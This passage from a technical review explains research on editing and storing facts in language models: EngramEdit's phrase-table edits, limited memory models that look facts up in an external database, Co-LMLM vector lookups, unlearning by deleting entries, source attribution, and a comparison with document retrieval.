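Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, identify three problems that make it hard to update facts through such a table. Two edits may need to change the same row in conflicting ways, a rephrased question may use rows that the edit didn't change, and unrelated text may use the edited rows.

Their method first asks the model to write several rewordings of the question. It then searches for one change to the table's output that makes the model give the new answer for all of them, much as ROME searches for a value. Next, it lists the rows that each wording uses at the last token of the subject. Finally, it calculates all the row changes together by minimising

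$$\lVert AU - B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ marks which table rows one wording uses. The change to table row $j$ is $u_j$, $U$ collects these changes, and $B$ contains the output changes needed for the edits. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases.

As a simplified example, suppose one wording uses two rows and the output has to change by 1. The row for a common phrase has a penalty of 1, and the row for a rare phrase has a penalty of 0.1. The best solution changes the common row by 0.08 and the rare row by 0.83. Together these changes add up to 0.92 of the target, and the output for text that contains only the common phrase hardly changes.

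Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that adds its rows together instead of using DeepSeek's gate. These are the results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact:

| Method | Edited questions | New paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| Training only the rows used at the subject in the original question | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
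| MoEEdit, which edits the MLP layers | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |

An edit to the table can be precise but miss many paraphrases, as happens when only the original question's rows are trained. Even with EngramEdit, about 2% of the new paraphrases used none of the rows changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases.

The model could also use the edited facts in questions that combine several facts. EngramEdit's accuracy on these questions was nearly three times that of the best competing method when the model reasoned step by step, but about the same as that of ordinary fine-tuning when it answered directly. Writing out an intermediate step can produce the phrase whose rows contain the edit, which may explain the difference. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability.

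EngramEdit is much better evidence that people can change facts through a phrase table than that the table stored them originally. The changed rows could override a fact stored elsewhere in the network, as ROME edits may do. When the researchers cancelled the row changes for a fact, the model usually went back to preferring the old answer, but this would happen whether the fact was originally stored in the table or elsewhere.

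### Limited memory language models

A more thorough approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained small models from scratch to look facts up in an external database. They changed "Large Memory" to "Limited Memory" in the title of the version published in 2026.

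The facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia first had to be marked. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model filtered out bad annotations. Another small model then learned from the remaining examples and annotated the whole collection. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", this model would insert a lookup with Napoleon as the entity and birth date as the relation, followed by the date. The annotations also supplied the database's 54.6 million triples, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value.

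During training, the model learns to write the lookup but receives no error signal for the value that comes back:

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions that contain returned values. In the error-driven memory, those positions add nothing to the weights. When the sentence then states the date, the model can copy it from the returned value, so there is little error to learn from there either.

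When the finished model writes a lookup, software searches the database for the entry closest in meaning to the query and inserts that entry's value into the text. The match doesn't have to be exact, but the software rejects entries that are too different from the query.

A model with 382 million parameters that looks up facts scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 14.0%. Llama 2 7B, which is almost 20 times larger, scored 34.0%. On a test of completing factual statements, the lookup model scored 58.1% and the ordinary one 52.0%.

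### Lookups without a written query

Triples leave out many facts, and a lookup fails if the model names the relation badly. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the triples with short pieces of text and the written queries with vectors.

The pipeline marks each fact in a document and writes a question that the fact answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two smaller models trained on those annotations did the rest. During training, the language model reads each document and, separately, the questions about it. As before, it learns to predict when a lookup should start but not the fact itself.

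A second training objective teaches it to form good queries. If $f_i$ is the model's activation vector where a lookup starts and $q_i$ is its vector for the matching question, one half of this objective is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers all the questions in the training batch. The other half swaps the roles of $f$ and $q$. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which makes small differences count. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 for the right question and 0.6 for a single wrong one, the right one gets a probability of about 95%.

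After training, the researchers ran the model over the documents again. At each marked fact, they stored the model's vector as a key and the exact words of the fact as its value. This produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and 2.2 billion once they added 90 billion tokens of web text. To answer a question, the model produces a marker that starts a lookup, and the software inserts the fact whose key is closest to the vector at that position. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the model continues without a stored fact.

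The best model, with 360 million parameters, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. This was about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ordinary model with the same size and training data scored 1.3%. The best model and the ordinary one did about equally well on tests of general language understanding, averaging 55.1% and 55.0%.

Most of the remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong fact. Of 45 errors among 100 PopQA questions, 32 came from this, 12 from not looking up the right thing, and only one from misusing a correct result. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model answered Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote a different book with the same title.

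### How much stays in the weights

Both research groups switched off the database to test what facts remained in the weights. Zhao and colleagues' model fell to 12.8% on FactScore, slightly below the ordinary model, and to 38.5% on completing statements. The model may have guessed some of those completions from the type of entity, but the researchers accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

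With the store switched off, Feldman and colleagues' best model scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%. On PopQA the two were close, at 17.3% and 18.9%, probably because an ordinary model this small has learned few of those facts. Surprisingly, the model without its store did better than the ordinary model on biographies, 16.2% against 11.9%, possibly because it wrote vaguer biographies with fewer errors to find.

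These tests have the same weakness as switching off Engram, because the researchers trained the models with lookups and then blocked the lookups. The weights might hold more than the scores suggest. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, Feldman and colleagues' annotation pipeline also missed 19 of 723 facts, and the model would have learned any such fact in the usual way. Some of the questions the pipeline generated also revealed facts that the model was supposed to look up.

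Even so, the model relies heavily on the store. Its PopQA accuracy was 50.6% with the store and 17.3% without it, so about two thirds of the right answers depended on a lookup. On SimpleQA Verified, almost all of the right answers did.

### Deleting and editing entries

If a fact is only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Both groups tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model trained on all the authors has to forget 5% of the data and behave like a model that was never trained on it. When the researchers deleted the relevant entries, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one trained without those authors, and its other abilities didn't suffer. NPO, a method that changes the weights to remove the same facts, also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

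A search for the closest match can still find a deleted fact, though. If someone deletes Napoleon's "birth date", for example, a lookup might still find his "date of birth". Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested for this by changing the database while keeping the model fixed. A small share of deleted facts survived, mostly because the model retrieved similar entries and not because its weights had memorised the facts. The rate was 0.7% with the database that Zhao and colleagues released and up to 13.6% with a version designed to make deletion difficult. Removing a fact from an ordinary database also requires finding every copy of it.

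Both groups say editing is as simple as deletion, since someone can replace the value in an entry, but their main experiments test deletion. Duplicates would cause the same problem for edits, and the model might then retrieve the old value for one wording and the new value for another. Related facts would need their own edits, as they do in a knowledge graph.

### Does an entry keep its source?

Zhao and colleagues define an entry as an entity, a relation and a value, with no field for the article it came from. Their database therefore separates facts from computation without keeping sources. Many articles could support the same entry, so a complete record would need a list of sources for each entry, as in Wikidata.

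The evidence is mixed on whether the later design keeps sources. Feldman and colleagues write that each entry is "grounded to a source document" and describe retrieved facts as attributable. But in their description of how to build the store, an entry consists only of a vector and the exact words of the fact. Without a link to the document, finding the source would mean searching the training text for those words, which would not work for an entry such as "1920".

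Adding the link would be easy, because the software creates each entry while reading a particular document. A four-byte document number for each of 2.2 billion entries would take about 9 GB, compared with roughly 210 GB for the compressed keys. For the question about *Rage*, a link to a page about Woodward's book would have shown the reader which book the answer was about.

With such a link, someone could change the document number and the system would name a different source for the same fact, a standard that ordinary models fail. However, the link would be in the store, and the weights would still contain no record of sources. The link also wouldn't cover answers the model gives without a lookup.

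### Retrieving whole documents

Retrieval-augmented generation keeps sources without any special training, because each passage it adds to the prompt comes from a page with a title and usually an address. But the model's weights still hold many of the same facts from training, so it can answer from memory and cite a passage it didn't use, as Abbas and colleagues found. A model that has learned few facts is less able to do this, so the sources it cites for looked-up facts should be better evidence of where its answers came from.

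Feldman and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 360 million parameters trained on the same text. For document retrieval, they used BM25 to add four 100-word Wikipedia passages to each prompt:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | Completing statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, with passages | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
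| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM, with passages | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

Neither approach is better on every test. Passages help a great deal with completing statements, probably because the test sentences closely match Wikipedia's wording, so a word search easily finds the right passage. Co-LMLM does better on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, but a better search method than BM25 might narrow that gap. Combining the two gives the best result on all four tests. A passage gives the reader some context for checking an answer, which a stored name or date doesn't.

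### What the separation costs

| Design | Are facts separate from computation? | Does it keep sources? | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engram | Partly, as vectors that people can't read | No | 203 GB of tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 40% of the model's files |
| Limited memory models | Mostly, as readable triples | No | Annotating the training text, and extra tokens for every query |
| Co-LMLM | Mostly, as readable text | Described as linked to documents, but the stored format has no such field | Annotating the training text, and storing up to 2.2 billion entries |
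| Document retrieval | No, the weights keep their facts | Yes | A search and a longer prompt for each question |

Engram adds little computation. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. In Cheng and colleagues' test with a table of 100 billion parameters, fetching rows this way slowed the model by at most 2.8%. Moving 20% to 25% of the model's spare capacity into the table gave the best results, and moving much more made the model worse.

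Co-LMLM forms each query in about 2.2 milliseconds, not counting the search, compared with 28.6 milliseconds for a version that writes its questions out. Its keys are a larger problem, because they are the model's own activations. Further training changes those activations, so the keys may no longer match the model's queries. Nearly all commercial models go through such training, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the store afterward. They also haven't tested the design on models with more than 360 million parameters, so nobody knows how well it would work in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.
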